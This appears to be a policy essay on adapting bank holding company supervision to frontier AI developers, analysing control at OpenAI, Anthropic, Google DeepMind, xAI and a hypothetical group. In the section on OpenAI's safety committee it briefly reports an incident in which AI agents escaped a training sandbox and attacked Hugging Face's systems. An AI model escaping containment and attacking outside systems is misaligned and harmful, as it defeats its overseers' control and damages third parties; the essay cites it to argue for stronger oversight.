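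Three banks with more than $100 billion in assets failed in 2023. Signature Bank and First Republic had no holding companies, so the stricter rules for large groups did not cover them. Silicon Valley Bank had one, but it had grown so quickly that most of those rules did not yet apply to it. The Fed's review that April found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not made it fix the known ones quickly enough.

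These cases can't show how often consolidated supervision works, because officials investigate banks that fail and rarely those that a supervisor kept out of trouble. But BCCI shows that a group can hide a great deal when no supervisor is responsible for all of it, and AIG and Silicon Valley Bank show that giving a supervisor that responsibility doesn't guarantee effective supervision.

### The same tools at Merrow

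Merrow Holdings, the parent in the earlier example, restarted a halted training run by replacing the directors of Merrow Labs. Suppose Labs holds the license and a new law makes its parent subject to consolidated supervision. Most of the banking tools have a plausible AI version:

| Tool in banking | Version for a frontier AI group |
|---|---|
| Approval before a company takes control of a bank | Approval before anyone takes control of the license holder, with proof of who is paying |
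| Group reports and examinations | Access to the parent's records on training, releases, security and safety budgets |
| Source of strength | A duty to fund safety and security, including an orderly shutdown |
| Limits on dealings with affiliates | No usable weights at unlicensed affiliates, and a limit on their training |
| Limits on other business | No general ban, but power to stop an activity that endangers the weights or safety work |
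| Orders, fines and forced sales | The same, against the parent as well as the license holder |
| No close equivalent | No power to reverse a halt |

**Funding.** Critics of the source-of-strength duty say it can make a parent spend money on a bank that will fail anyway. An AI regulator can avoid this because it doesn't need to keep Labs in business. Holdings would only have to guarantee the cost of an orderly shutdown. If safety and security at Labs cost $15 million a month and dealing with every copy of the weights would take six months, the guarantee would be $90 million. Given how long the Silvergate order took, the money should be set aside in advance, like Pellan's safety account. Setting it aside matters even more if the parent is a trust that appoints directors and has no money of its own.

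The regulator would also need an equivalent of the dividend rule. If Labs falls below its required number of safety staff, Holdings should not be able to take cash or engineers from it.

**Weights.** A percentage limit makes sense for loans, since a bank that lends half as much to an affiliate can lose only half as much. But one complete copy of the weights is enough to run the model, so unlicensed affiliates should have no usable copy. Merrow Pay could still use the model to detect fraud by sending requests to Labs like any other customer, with the same safeguards.

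The banking rule on outsiders would carry over almost word for word. If Labs gives the weights to a contractor that runs them for Merrow Pay, that would count as giving them to Merrow Pay. The rule on bad loans has a counterpart too. If Merrow Tuning trains a model and wants Labs to release it under Labs's license, Labs should first have to do its own tests and be free to refuse.

A numerical limit can work for computing that one affiliate supplies to another. Suppose Merrow Cloud rents Merrow Pay enough machines for 10²⁴ training operations a day, so that Merrow Pay would reach the 10²⁶ threshold for a frontier model in 100 days. A rule could require Merrow Cloud to tell the regulator once an affiliate has used 10²⁵ operations on one model. That would happen on day 10, leaving the regulator 90 days to ask what the model is for. The count should include every affiliate's work on the same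 model, because otherwise two sister companies could split the training and each stay under the limit.

Neither limit would cover everything. A researcher who moves from Labs to Merrow Pay brings a good deal of knowledge about training models, which can't be recorded in a list of copies.

The group's records should let an inspector follow a decision from one company to another. If the board of Holdings discussed the June launch, the inspector needs the minutes, the budget papers and the messages to Labs, but not a report on card fees. BCCI's move to Abu Dhabi is a good reason to require the group to keep copies in the regulator's country.

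**Halts.** Banking law is less helpful here because the Fed wants parents involved. It expects a holding company to provide managerial strength as well as money, and its board to know what is happening at the bank. Some of that involvement is worth keeping. Holdings should accept the same ban on reversing halts as Pellan Group did, but its board should be able to stop the run if it learns of a danger that Labs has missed.

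That ban would not be enough by itself, since Holdings could again appoint directors who would restart a halted run. But barring Holdings from replacing directors during a halt would protect incompetent or dishonest ones. A better rule would let Holdings replace them but keep the halt in place until the regulator has reviewed the failed test and the new board's reasons for restarting.

### Money lost and models released

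The best reason to doubt the analogy is that when a bank fails, the harm is mainly lost money, which someone can replace. If Alder Bank loses $1 billion, its parent or the deposit insurer can put in $1 billion, even weeks later. If someone steals the weights from Merrow Labs and uses them to help make a biological weapon, a payment from Holdings might compensate some victims, but it would not recover every copy or undo the harm. An AI regulator should therefore care less than the Fed does about the parent's balance sheet, and more about what the parent can do before a release.

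The case for placing burdens on the parent also differs. The Fed argues that parents should support their banks because they benefit from owning companies with public protection. AI developers have no deposit insurance, but Holdings does profit from a business that nobody may enter without a license, and outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. These seem fair reasons to make Holdings pay for safety and security, but not to supervise the financial health of its payments business or keep Holdings out of other industries.

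But the two problems that led to much of holding company law do not depend on deposits. A parent can put pressure on the licensed company. For example, a holding company short of cash can take dividends from its bank, and Merrow Holdings could cut the safety staff to save money. A group can also move an activity to a company outside the license, as banks did with their affiliates before the 1930s and as Merrow could do by training models at Merrow Pay. Approval, access to records and limits on affiliates address these problems, so they are the tools most worth copying.

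AIG also shows the risk of copying the purpose of bank law too closely. The OTS was supposed to protect the thrift, and Financial Products had nothing to do with the thrift. If an AI statute protected only the license holder, a regulator might ignore a dangerous model at Merrow Tuning because it posed no risk to Labs. The statute should instead aim to prevent severe harm from frontier AI work anywhere in the group.

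### Staff, cost and avoidance

An agency smaller than the Fed could supervise a dozen AI groups. If the regulator assigned ten examiners to each group and shared 40 specialists in areas such as security and biology across all of them, it would need 160 people. At $500,000 a year per person, including equipment and overhead, the total would be $80 million a year, or about $6.7 million per group. Large bank holding companies already pay assessments toward the cost of their stricter supervision, and large AI developers will pay assessments toward the cost of New York's regulator.

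Hiring the right people would be harder than paying for them. The OTS was a thrift regulator that also supervised large insurance and finance groups. At the end of 2008, it supervised thrifts with $1.2 trillion in assets and holding companies with about $6.1 trillion, according to Polakoff (2009), then its acting director. An AI regulator could make the opposite mistake by hiring only machine-learning engineers. To understand what happened at Merrow in March, it would also need someone who can read a shareholder agreement and notice that a budget cut has removed most of a safety team.

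Heavy supervision can also drive parents away. After Congress tightened the rules in 2010, most insurers that owned banks or thrifts got rid of them to escape the Fed's supervision. Zions, a large bank, gave up its holding company in 2018, reportedly to avoid the stricter rules for large groups. A parent with other businesses might likewise sell its AI laboratory, or give up control on paper and keep it in practice. Regulators could reduce the temptation by keeping the duties narrow and, like the Fed, leaving simple, well-run groups mostly alone. A conglomerate might also put its AI companies under a separate holding company so that examiners could ignore its other businesses.

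The SEC's monitors saw the risks at Bear Stearns and did not act, so more staff would not have solved the problem. The inspector general recommended a formal system for tracking problems until the firm had fixed them. An AI license could go further by setting a deadline for each fix and a penalty for missing it. If examiners find that Merrow Cloud's administrators can copy weights without a second person's approval, Holdings might have 60 days to pay for a fix. On day 61, Labs would lose permission to start new frontier training runs until the fix was in place, unless the regulator published its reasons for allowing more time.

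## Control without majority ownership: the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust

A list of shareholders is a poor guide to who controls OpenAI or Anthropic, though it is enough to show who controls Merrow or Pellan. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owns about a quarter of the company that makes ChatGPT but appoints all of its directors. At Anthropic, once its planned stock offering closes, a trust will choose most of the directors and a company formed by the founders will normally choose the rest. Each will hold a single special share that gives it this power but no claim on profits.

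### How OpenAI's nonprofit kept control

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit business in 2019. It later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes how the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, prompted OpenAI to change the plan. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case include everyone, because its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

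Under the plan that both officials accepted in October 2025, the business became OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion and said the Foundation would receive more equity if the PBC reached a valuation milestone. The stake is 26%, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a commentary Bracy (2026) wrote with Orson Aguilar. By June 2026 OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion, which would make 26% worth about $222 billion.

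The Foundation controls the PBC through a separate class of shares, Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what these shares do. As long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares, it alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public purpose, to sell material assets, or, except in some acquisitions, to issue other shares that vote on directors.

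The memorandum uses the word "sole" to describe the power to appoint directors but not the power to remove them. Ordinary shareholders might therefore also be able to remove directors, although they could not choose the replacements. A regulator should check the PBC's charter for such a power, because it would give shareholders some influence over whoever appoints the board.

OpenAI announced in June that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO) but had not decided on the timing (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). New shares would dilute the Foundation's stake, as they diluted the owners' stakes at Tarn, but would not reduce its power over the board. Bracy points out that the Foundation could sell its entire stake and still control the board.

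The memorandum is probably the closest thing a frontier developer has to a parent undertaking. The Foundation must give Attorney General Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, or a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares. Bonta can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But the attorney general's authority comes from charity law, and the memorandum contains no fixed penalties and no promise that the Foundation will leave a halt in place.

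### What OpenAI's safety committee can stop

The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by computer scientist Zico Kolter. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. Since the committee belongs to the Foundation, its authority over the PBC depends partly on a contract between the Foundation and the PBC. The memorandum requires the contract to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions.

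Kolter can observe all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives the information that its directors regularly get. The committee's chair cannot be a PBC director, but the memorandum does not apply this rule to the other members.

Directors of a PBC must usually balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests, but OpenAI's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. This is a stronger duty than Anthropic's directors have. Directors could still disagree about what the mission requires, because one could sincerely believe that humanity would benefit from releasing a model before a less careful rival does. Bracy adds that the charter does not define "safety and security decisions." If the PBC cuts its security budget by a fifth to save money, its directors might call that an ordinary financial decision and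 take shareholders into account.

The memorandum expressly mentions halting releases but not training runs. The committee oversees the development of models, so its approval right may well cover training, though a company in a hurry could dispute that. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the memorandum, describes an incident in July 2026. A group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment for running models, and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The power to halt releases would not by itself have prevented this attack, because it began during training. A license would need to give someone clear authority over training and internal use as well.

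The Foundation and the PBC could also change their contract. They must send Bonta any material amendment "promptly," which could mean after it takes effect. But a material change to the committee's authority requires advance notice, so the timing of the notice might depend on how their lawyers describe the change.

### Nine directors on both boards

Critics say the Foundation's control is nominal because nearly the same people run the Foundation and the PBC. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the Foundation's board has 11 members, and all but Kolter and Paul Christiano also sit on the PBC's board. The Foundation appointed Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026. Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July.

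Christiano was appointed seven weeks before a deadline. Jennings had required that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the PBC's board. The California memorandum, worded slightly differently, requires "at least one current NFP director" (the "NFP" is the Foundation) besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant someone already on the board in October 2025, appointing a newcomer would not have been enough, and one of the directors who sat on both boards should have left the PBC's. But even the critics count Christiano as meeting the requirement, and a court would probably agree.

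A majority of the Foundation's board is six votes, so Kolter and Christiano would need four more votes from people who also sit on the PBC's board to overrule the PBC. The memorandum requires those shared directors to take annual training on their duties to each organization. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

The critics also question how independent some directors are. A majority of the PBC's board must have no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but the board itself decides who qualifies. *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum, and reports that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras.

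Taylor calls the structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today." The attorneys general don't go that far, but the conditions they obtained offer a fair answer to the complaint about overlapping boards. Directors who sit on both boards don't have conflicting duties on safety, because both roles require them to consider only the mission. Kolter and Christiano have no job at the PBC to lose if they raise concerns. The attorneys general can also act if the directors ignore their duties, and according to Bracy, Bonta's office has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI.

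The critics have the better argument about how the Foundation would behave, but calling its legal power "nominal" goes too far, because the Foundation can replace the PBC's board. Still, nine people may not use that power against decisions they made themselves. A duty to consider only the mission does little to correct a director's honest overconfidence in the company's plans, and an attorney general may learn of a bad decision only after the release. Two separate directors can help uncover a problem but are too few to win a vote on it.

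Records of past decisions would be better evidence than the number of shared seats. A regulator could ask for a list of every case in which the committee delayed a model or demanded a further safeguard, along with what the PBC did next. If the committee had twice delayed a profitable release for a month, the overlap would be much less worrying.

### Anthropic's five kinds of shares

Anthropic, PBC has no parent that owns a majority of its shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October to sell shares to the public, divides its stock into five classes:

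| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with one share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | The founders' company, with one share | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | No |
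| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

(The letters are a trap for anyone comparing the two groups. Class N stock controls OpenAI's board, while at Anthropic it normally has no vote.)

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic. Its outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the Class T stock would let the trustees elect a growing number of directors. By October 2026, the trustees had the right to fill four of the seven board seats.

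One of the five trustee positions was empty that month, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The other four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and physicist Christopher Stubbs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The four trustees' backgrounds fit that description, though a trustee who only chooses directors may not need to understand a safety test.

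*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's IPO filing gives the trust no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. A few days before the filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, reported that the trust could block major decisions under undisclosed terms.

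The two accounts may be consistent. According to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the company's charter before the IPO required it to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trust could then ask its directors to stop the transfer, or could replace them. But it could not veto the transfer unless another agreement gave it that right.

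The founders' company belongs to Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lichtenberg reports that each of them owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of Anthropic. By those figures, the founders together own roughly 10% of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce their combined stake to about 2%, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the general votes.

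If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. For example, if Class A shareholders vote 70% to 30% for a proposal, it passes with 70% of the total vote. A split among the founders therefore lets other shareholders decide the outcome, which they otherwise could not do.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

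According to the earliest public descriptions of Anthropic's trust, a large enough majority of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. A critical essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, collected statements to this effect by Anthropic and the trust's lawyers. The lawyers called this a "failsafe" that protected stockholders, but the critic worried that investors could use it to remove the trust just when it got in their way.

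As of early October 2026, the company's charter contained no such override, according to loops. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required consent from the trust and from large majorities of several share classes. loops inferred that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. The trust also appeared to be party to a separate, unpublished voting agreement that might limit its choice of directors.

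Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Popular AI reports that the employees' Class E shares vote on "specified protections," and they would probably take part through that vote. Requiring the employees' support makes the trust harder to overrule than if the founders could act alone. But employees who hold stock may lose money from a long halt, so they are not a neutral check.

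A regulator would need to know whether such a vote requires only a bare majority of employees, whether former employees count, and how many days must pass between the proposal and the vote. The regulator would have time to respond to an override that takes three months, but not to one that the founders and employees can complete by email in an evening.

The trust can lose influence without anyone voting to overrule it. Jay Kreps resigned as a director in May 2026, and loops found that the trust had still not filled the seat by October 7. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive normally broke a tie. Although the trust had the right to appoint a majority of the board, it could therefore lose a vote on a release even if all its directors agreed.

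The founders' power can also end without a sale. The Class F share disappears once their company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The Class T share has no end date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders leave. Before then, if only three founders remain, any two of them are a majority and can decide how to cast 50.1% of the votes.

### Applying the banking test

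The Foundation, the trust and the founders' company would each have control under US banking law without any need for the Federal Reserve to judge their influence. Each holds at least 25% of a class of voting shares, and two of them also choose a majority of a board:

| Body | Does it hold 25% of a voting class? | Does it choose a majority of the directors? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Yes, the Class N stock | Yes, all of them |
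| Anthropic's trust | Yes, the only Class T share | Yes, four of seven in October 2026 |
| Anthropic's founders' company | Yes, the only Class F share, with 50.1% of general votes | No, only those the trust does not elect |

All three probably count as companies under the Bank Holding Company Act, including the founders' limited liability company. Anthropic's trust would count unless its terms require it to end within the period allowed for family trusts. The Class T share has no end date, which suggests the trust has none either, but a regulator should read the trust agreement to be sure.

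Banking law would overlook the founders as individuals. Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic before the filing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. But *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that he is also the chief executive, a director, and one of seven people who decide how to cast the Class F votes, and that he votes shares belonging to two charities. An AI regulator should vet all seven founders personally, even though it needs only one undertaking from their company.

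The modified test for AI, based on who can order a run, force a release or reverse a halt, distinguishes the three bodies more usefully. The Foundation has the most direct power, because its committee can stop a release and its board can change the committee. Anthropic's trust must work through the directors it elects. The founders' company elects only a minority of the board, but the company's members include the executives who run Anthropic, so the founders may not need their special share to restart a model.

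### The license holder in each group

OpenAI Group PBC is the obvious candidate to hold OpenAI's license, but the regulator should first check whether a subsidiary develops the models. A deputy general counsel of a third company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, signed the California memorandum for the nonprofit. If OpCo employs the researchers or controls access to the model weights, it should hold the license, either alone or jointly with the PBC.

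The Foundation can replace the PBC's directors as quickly as Merrow Holdings replaced those of Merrow Labs, and the memorandum does not stop it from doing so to restart a halted model. This weakens the case for licensing only the PBC, which is still reasonable because the attorneys general already supervise the Foundation and a second set of promises could produce conflicting instructions.

The Foundation also differs from Pellan Group, which only had to promise not to interfere. Through its committee, it has the last word on releases, and the regulator should want it to use that power. The better arrangement is to put the Foundation on the license beside the PBC, with one stated role, much as the Vogtle license distinguishes the owners from the operator. The conditions for that role might be:

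- The committee can halt training and internal use as well as releases.
- Nobody can lift a committee halt without the consent of every director who sits only on the Foundation's board. At present that means Kolter and Christiano. If fewer than two people hold such seats, the regulator must approve the restart.
- The Foundation can replace the PBC's directors or the committee's members during a halt, but the halt continues until the regulator has reviewed it.
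- The Foundation needs the regulator's approval to give up its Class N shares, instead of only giving notice.

Requiring both directors to consent would give each a veto. One could be mistaken, ill or stubborn, so the PBC should be able to ask the regulator to decide within, say, ten days.

Anthropic, PBC should hold the license, again after a check for subsidiaries that train models or hold weights. Neither the trust nor the founders' company has a formal role in training, storing or releasing models, so adding them to the license would make them responsible for work they don't do. They should sign undertakings to the regulator instead.

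The trust could promise to fill any empty board seat within 60 days, to report changes among the trustees, and not to replace directors to restart a halted model. The founders' company could promise to report any founder's departure and not to vote to overrule the trust during a halt. Employees also vote on overruling the trust, and collecting promises from thousands of them would be impractical for a regulator. Anthropic could solve this by changing its charter or the trust agreement so that no override takes effect during a halt without the regulator's consent.

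One argument for licensing Anthropic, PBC alone is that the trustees' independence is valuable and legal duties might discourage good people from serving. The undertakings should therefore bind the trust without making trustees personally liable, and should not require them to certify that a model is safe. Anyone who would decline to serve because of a promise to fill empty seats is probably unsuited to being a trustee.

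### What a regulator gains from binding a body with few staff

Licensing the Foundation, or requiring a signature from Anthropic's trust, would give the regulator legal authority over people who can overrule the license holder. The regulator could demand their minutes, require notice before they act, and ask a court to stop them. It would not gain a second expert opinion or evidence that a model is safe, because the Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees cannot do the work of the researchers who run safety tests.

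That authority would be worth having even over a trust with no employees. Suppose the trust removes four directors at 9 a.m. and the new board restarts a halted run at noon. If only Anthropic, PBC is bound, the regulator can punish the company after the restart. If the trust has promised to give five days' notice before replacing directors during a halt, the regulator can go to court as soon as it learns of a breach. The judge doesn't first have to decide whether the trust has any obligation to the regulator.

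The Foundation could pay a $10 million fine because it has billions of dollars in assets, although the money would come out of its charitable work. Anthropic's trust and the founders' company get no income from their special shares, so they may be unable to pay a fine. The statute could instead void any vote they cast in breach of an undertaking. The new directors would then never have taken office, and their order to restart would be invalid.

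A body that makes safety decisions also needs people who can examine the evidence. *OpenAI Report Card* repeats another group's doubts about relying on a handful of part-time directors. The memorandum sets no staffing level for the committee, although the report card treats proper staffing as one of the memorandum's requirements. The memorandum does require the PBC to supply the Foundation, free of charge, with the people, technology and services the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

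This gives the committee access to experts, but their careers depend on the company it is checking. The Foundation could instead employ 12 reviewers itself. At $500,000 each, they would cost $6 million a year, a tiny fraction of the $25 billion that the Foundation has committed to health and AI resilience. The PBC would have to give them the test results and access to the model itself, and only the Foundation could dismiss them.

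Anthropic's trust needs less, because its trustees judge directors rather than models. The regulator could send the trustees a copy of every serious finding about the company. They would then know if the directors they had elected were ignoring a problem, without hiring anyone to look for it.

### When the controller and the license holder disagree

Suppose OpenAI's committee halts a release because a model gave too much help with a simulated cyberattack, and the PBC's executives think the test was badly designed. Under the existing arrangements, they need the committee's approval to release the model. But they could ask the Foundation's board to replace some of the committee's members or narrow its authority. Nine of the 11 people deciding would also be directors of the PBC. The memorandum would require them to tell Bonta in advance about a material change to the committee's authority, but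 not about a change in its members.

Under the license conditions above, the executives could not get the model released by replacing the committee. They could still argue that the test was wrong, but they would have to persuade either Kolter and Christiano or the regulator.

Staff can also pressure a board into reversing a decision it had the formal power to make. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision, as Fortune (2026) recounts. That dispute was about who should lead the company, but a board facing the same threat over a model release might give way just as fast.

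A license would weaken the threat somewhat. The board could not agree to end a halt that only the regulator can lift, and employees who left could not continue the work at a company without a license. They would lose little by leaving, though, if they had an offer from a company that already held one. Some of the pressure that once fell on the board would probably shift to the regulator's staff.

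Fortune compares OpenAI's arrangement with that of Ben & Jerry's. Unilever owned the company but could not easily remove its independent board. During a conflict over Ben & Jerry's political stance, seven US states divested pension-fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. A safety committee that nobody can overrule could likewise impose large costs for a poor reason, or delay a model to win an unrelated dispute about the chief executive.

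A halt ordered by a controller should therefore expire after 14 days unless the controller gives the regulator a written safety reason. If the controller gives one, the halt should continue until the regulator decides whether to lift it. The license holder would have to show that a restart is safe, but it could make its case to a regulator outside the group.

At Anthropic, the more likely problem is that the trust wants to stop a model but has no direct way to do it. It can ask the directors it elected to vote for a halt. If all four are in place and agree, they win four to three. If one of their seats is empty, the vote could be tied three to three, and the chief executive could break the tie if the tie-breaking rule survives the IPO. The trust could also replace directors who refuse, but that may take too long, since Kreps's seat stayed empty for more than four months and a model can be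 released in a day.

The trustees need a faster way to report suspected breaches. The license could let any two of them go directly to the regulator, which would have to send an inspector within 24 hours. The inspector could order a temporary halt if the evidence supported it. This would provide a quick response without giving the trust authority over daily management or requiring Anthropic to reorganize its board.

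A dispute among the founders could be more awkward. Suppose six remain and split three to three over restarting a halted model, then cannot agree on candidates at the next board election. The Class F votes would follow those of the Class A shareholders, who may be losing money every week the model stays off the market. Public investors would in effect choose the directors whom the founders normally elect, and those directors could join with a single director elected by the trust to vote for a restart. The license should keep the halt in place through such an election, until the regulator has reviewed the new board's evidence.

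## A developer inside a conglomerate: Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides AI, so a regulator that licensed either one would have little else to supervise. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, shares a corporate group with a search engine, a cloud business and YouTube. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, now belongs to a company that launches rockets and sells satellite internet service. In both groups the parent clearly controls the lab, but it is harder to say which legal entity the lab is.

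### The division and the British company

Google bought the British startup DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its research teams, in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) describes Google DeepMind as a division of Google. A division has no legal personality, so it cannot hold a license.

The startup's old company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, still exists, but a regulator would be wrong to pick it as the license holder because of its name. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, the company sells research to other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. They paid it £1,325 million that year. But other Alphabet companies employ its whole workforce, and they charged it £1,011.9 million for staff and related costs. Demis Hassabis, who then ran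 Google DeepMind, was not one of its two directors.

The company's tangible assets were worth £176,000, all furniture and fixtures. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy in 2024, an average of about 840 kilowatts. A large AI data center can draw more than a hundred times as much, so the company almost certainly does not run the computers that train Gemini. Combining DeepMind and Google Brain was the largest reorganization in the lab's history. It changed who worked with whom, but according to the accounts it "had no impact on the operations of the company," which went on selling research to its affiliates.

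The accounts do not name the companies that employ the researchers. FutureSearch, in a forecast of DeepMind's British headcount, found no employee count in the accounts for 2019 to 2024 and suggested Google UK Limited as a possible substitute. Other functions are also only partly visible from outside:

| Function | What public evidence suggests | What the regulator should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to train | Google DeepMind's managers, under Alphabet's chief executive | Approvals for the last large run |
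| Employing the researchers | Alphabet companies other than DeepMind Technologies Limited | Payroll, by company and country |
| Holding the weights | Little, since the British company treats research as an expense and would not list the weights as an asset | Every copy and key, and the contracts on who owns the research |
| Running the computers | Not DeepMind Technologies Limited | Data-center leases and administrator accounts |
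| Deploying | Probably Google LLC in the United States and Google Ireland Limited in most of Europe, as for other Google services | The current Gemini terms in each market |
| Halting a release | Internal safety councils, some at Google DeepMind and some at Google | Minutes, and who can overrule each council |
| Signing commitments | "Google," the name on the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models | The signature page |

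The safety councils need particular attention because, unlike company boards, they have only the authority that Google's managers give them, and those managers could presumably take it back.

Decisions about who leads the lab also come from above it. In August 2026 Sundar Pichai, who heads both Google and Alphabet, announced that Hassabis would become Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu became the division's senior vice president. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that the change followed model delays and several prominent departures. Hassabis welcomed the change as a chance to leave daily operations. DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, a statement on Alphabet's website,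 describes a similar chain of command, in which managers report to the Alphabet board on matters such as compliance and the British company's directors receive the same information.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's managers negotiated with Google for years for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, for their most sensitive research. They feared that a single company would control powerful AI, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). Google ended the talks in 2021. Fudzilla's guess that Google wanted to keep control of the technology is plausible. Google also had a commercial reason to refuse, since it would have been paying for research that it could not direct.

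DeepMind had famous founders and researchers whom Google could not easily have replaced, but it still could not get autonomy without Google's consent. A regulator that wants a lab to have independent authority should therefore make that authority a condition of the license rather than leave the lab to negotiate for it. The failed talks are not evidence that Google ever overrode a safety decision.

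### xAI after the merger

SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), dated January 31, set out two successive mergers. X.AI Holdings Corp. would first become a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX. It would then merge into a second SpaceX subsidiary, which would take the name X.AI Holdings LLC, and the old corporation would cease to exist. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the acquisition took effect on February 2. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

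It is less clear what has happened to the LLC since then. In May, according to China Daily's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026), Elon Musk wrote that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and that its products would come from "SpaceXAI." dev.ua's *Elon Musk liquidated xAI and created SpaceXAI* later reported that xAI had ceased to exist as a legal entity. But Fifthrow's *From xAI to SpaceXAI* found no dissolution filing as of May, and neither of these last two sources is strong. Nevada's company register would show whether the LLC still exists. The regulator would also need its payroll and contracts, because the LLC could still be registered but have become an empty company.

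Musk clearly controls the group. SpaceX's prospectus estimated that he would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the company went public in June. His Class B shares elect a majority of the board, and he is also chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. The merger agreement refers to xAI's "sole director," so xAI had only one board member before the merger.

The AI business also needs the group's money. Tunguz, an investor who analyzed the filing, put the AI segment's 2025 revenue at $3.2 billion, or 17% of SpaceX's total, and its capital spending at $12.7 billion, or about 61% of SpaceX's total. The segment's revenue includes advertising on X, the social network, so Grok alone earned less.

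A parent's public filings may leave out things that matter to an AI regulator. A shareholder group complained that SpaceX's prospectus did not mention that xAI co-founders had left after the merger, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). A license should require the holder to report such departures itself.

### The parent, the lab or a company in between

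**Licensing the parent** is a better option at Google than at Merrow, because Google LLC has its own engineers and probably sells Gemini to American customers. It also supports DeepMind Technologies Limited financially. If Google LLC directs the researchers and can halt a training run, it could carry out the license conditions. Its parent, Alphabet, would then give undertakings like Pellan Group's.

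As at Merrow, the difficulty is that the company also does a lot of other work. The regulator could limit the conditions to frontier work, but it would have to keep deciding which work counts. Suppose a Search team adapts Gemini to answer medical questions, using a tenth of the computing that went into the original model. An inspector might call that frontier development even if Google considers it a search feature.

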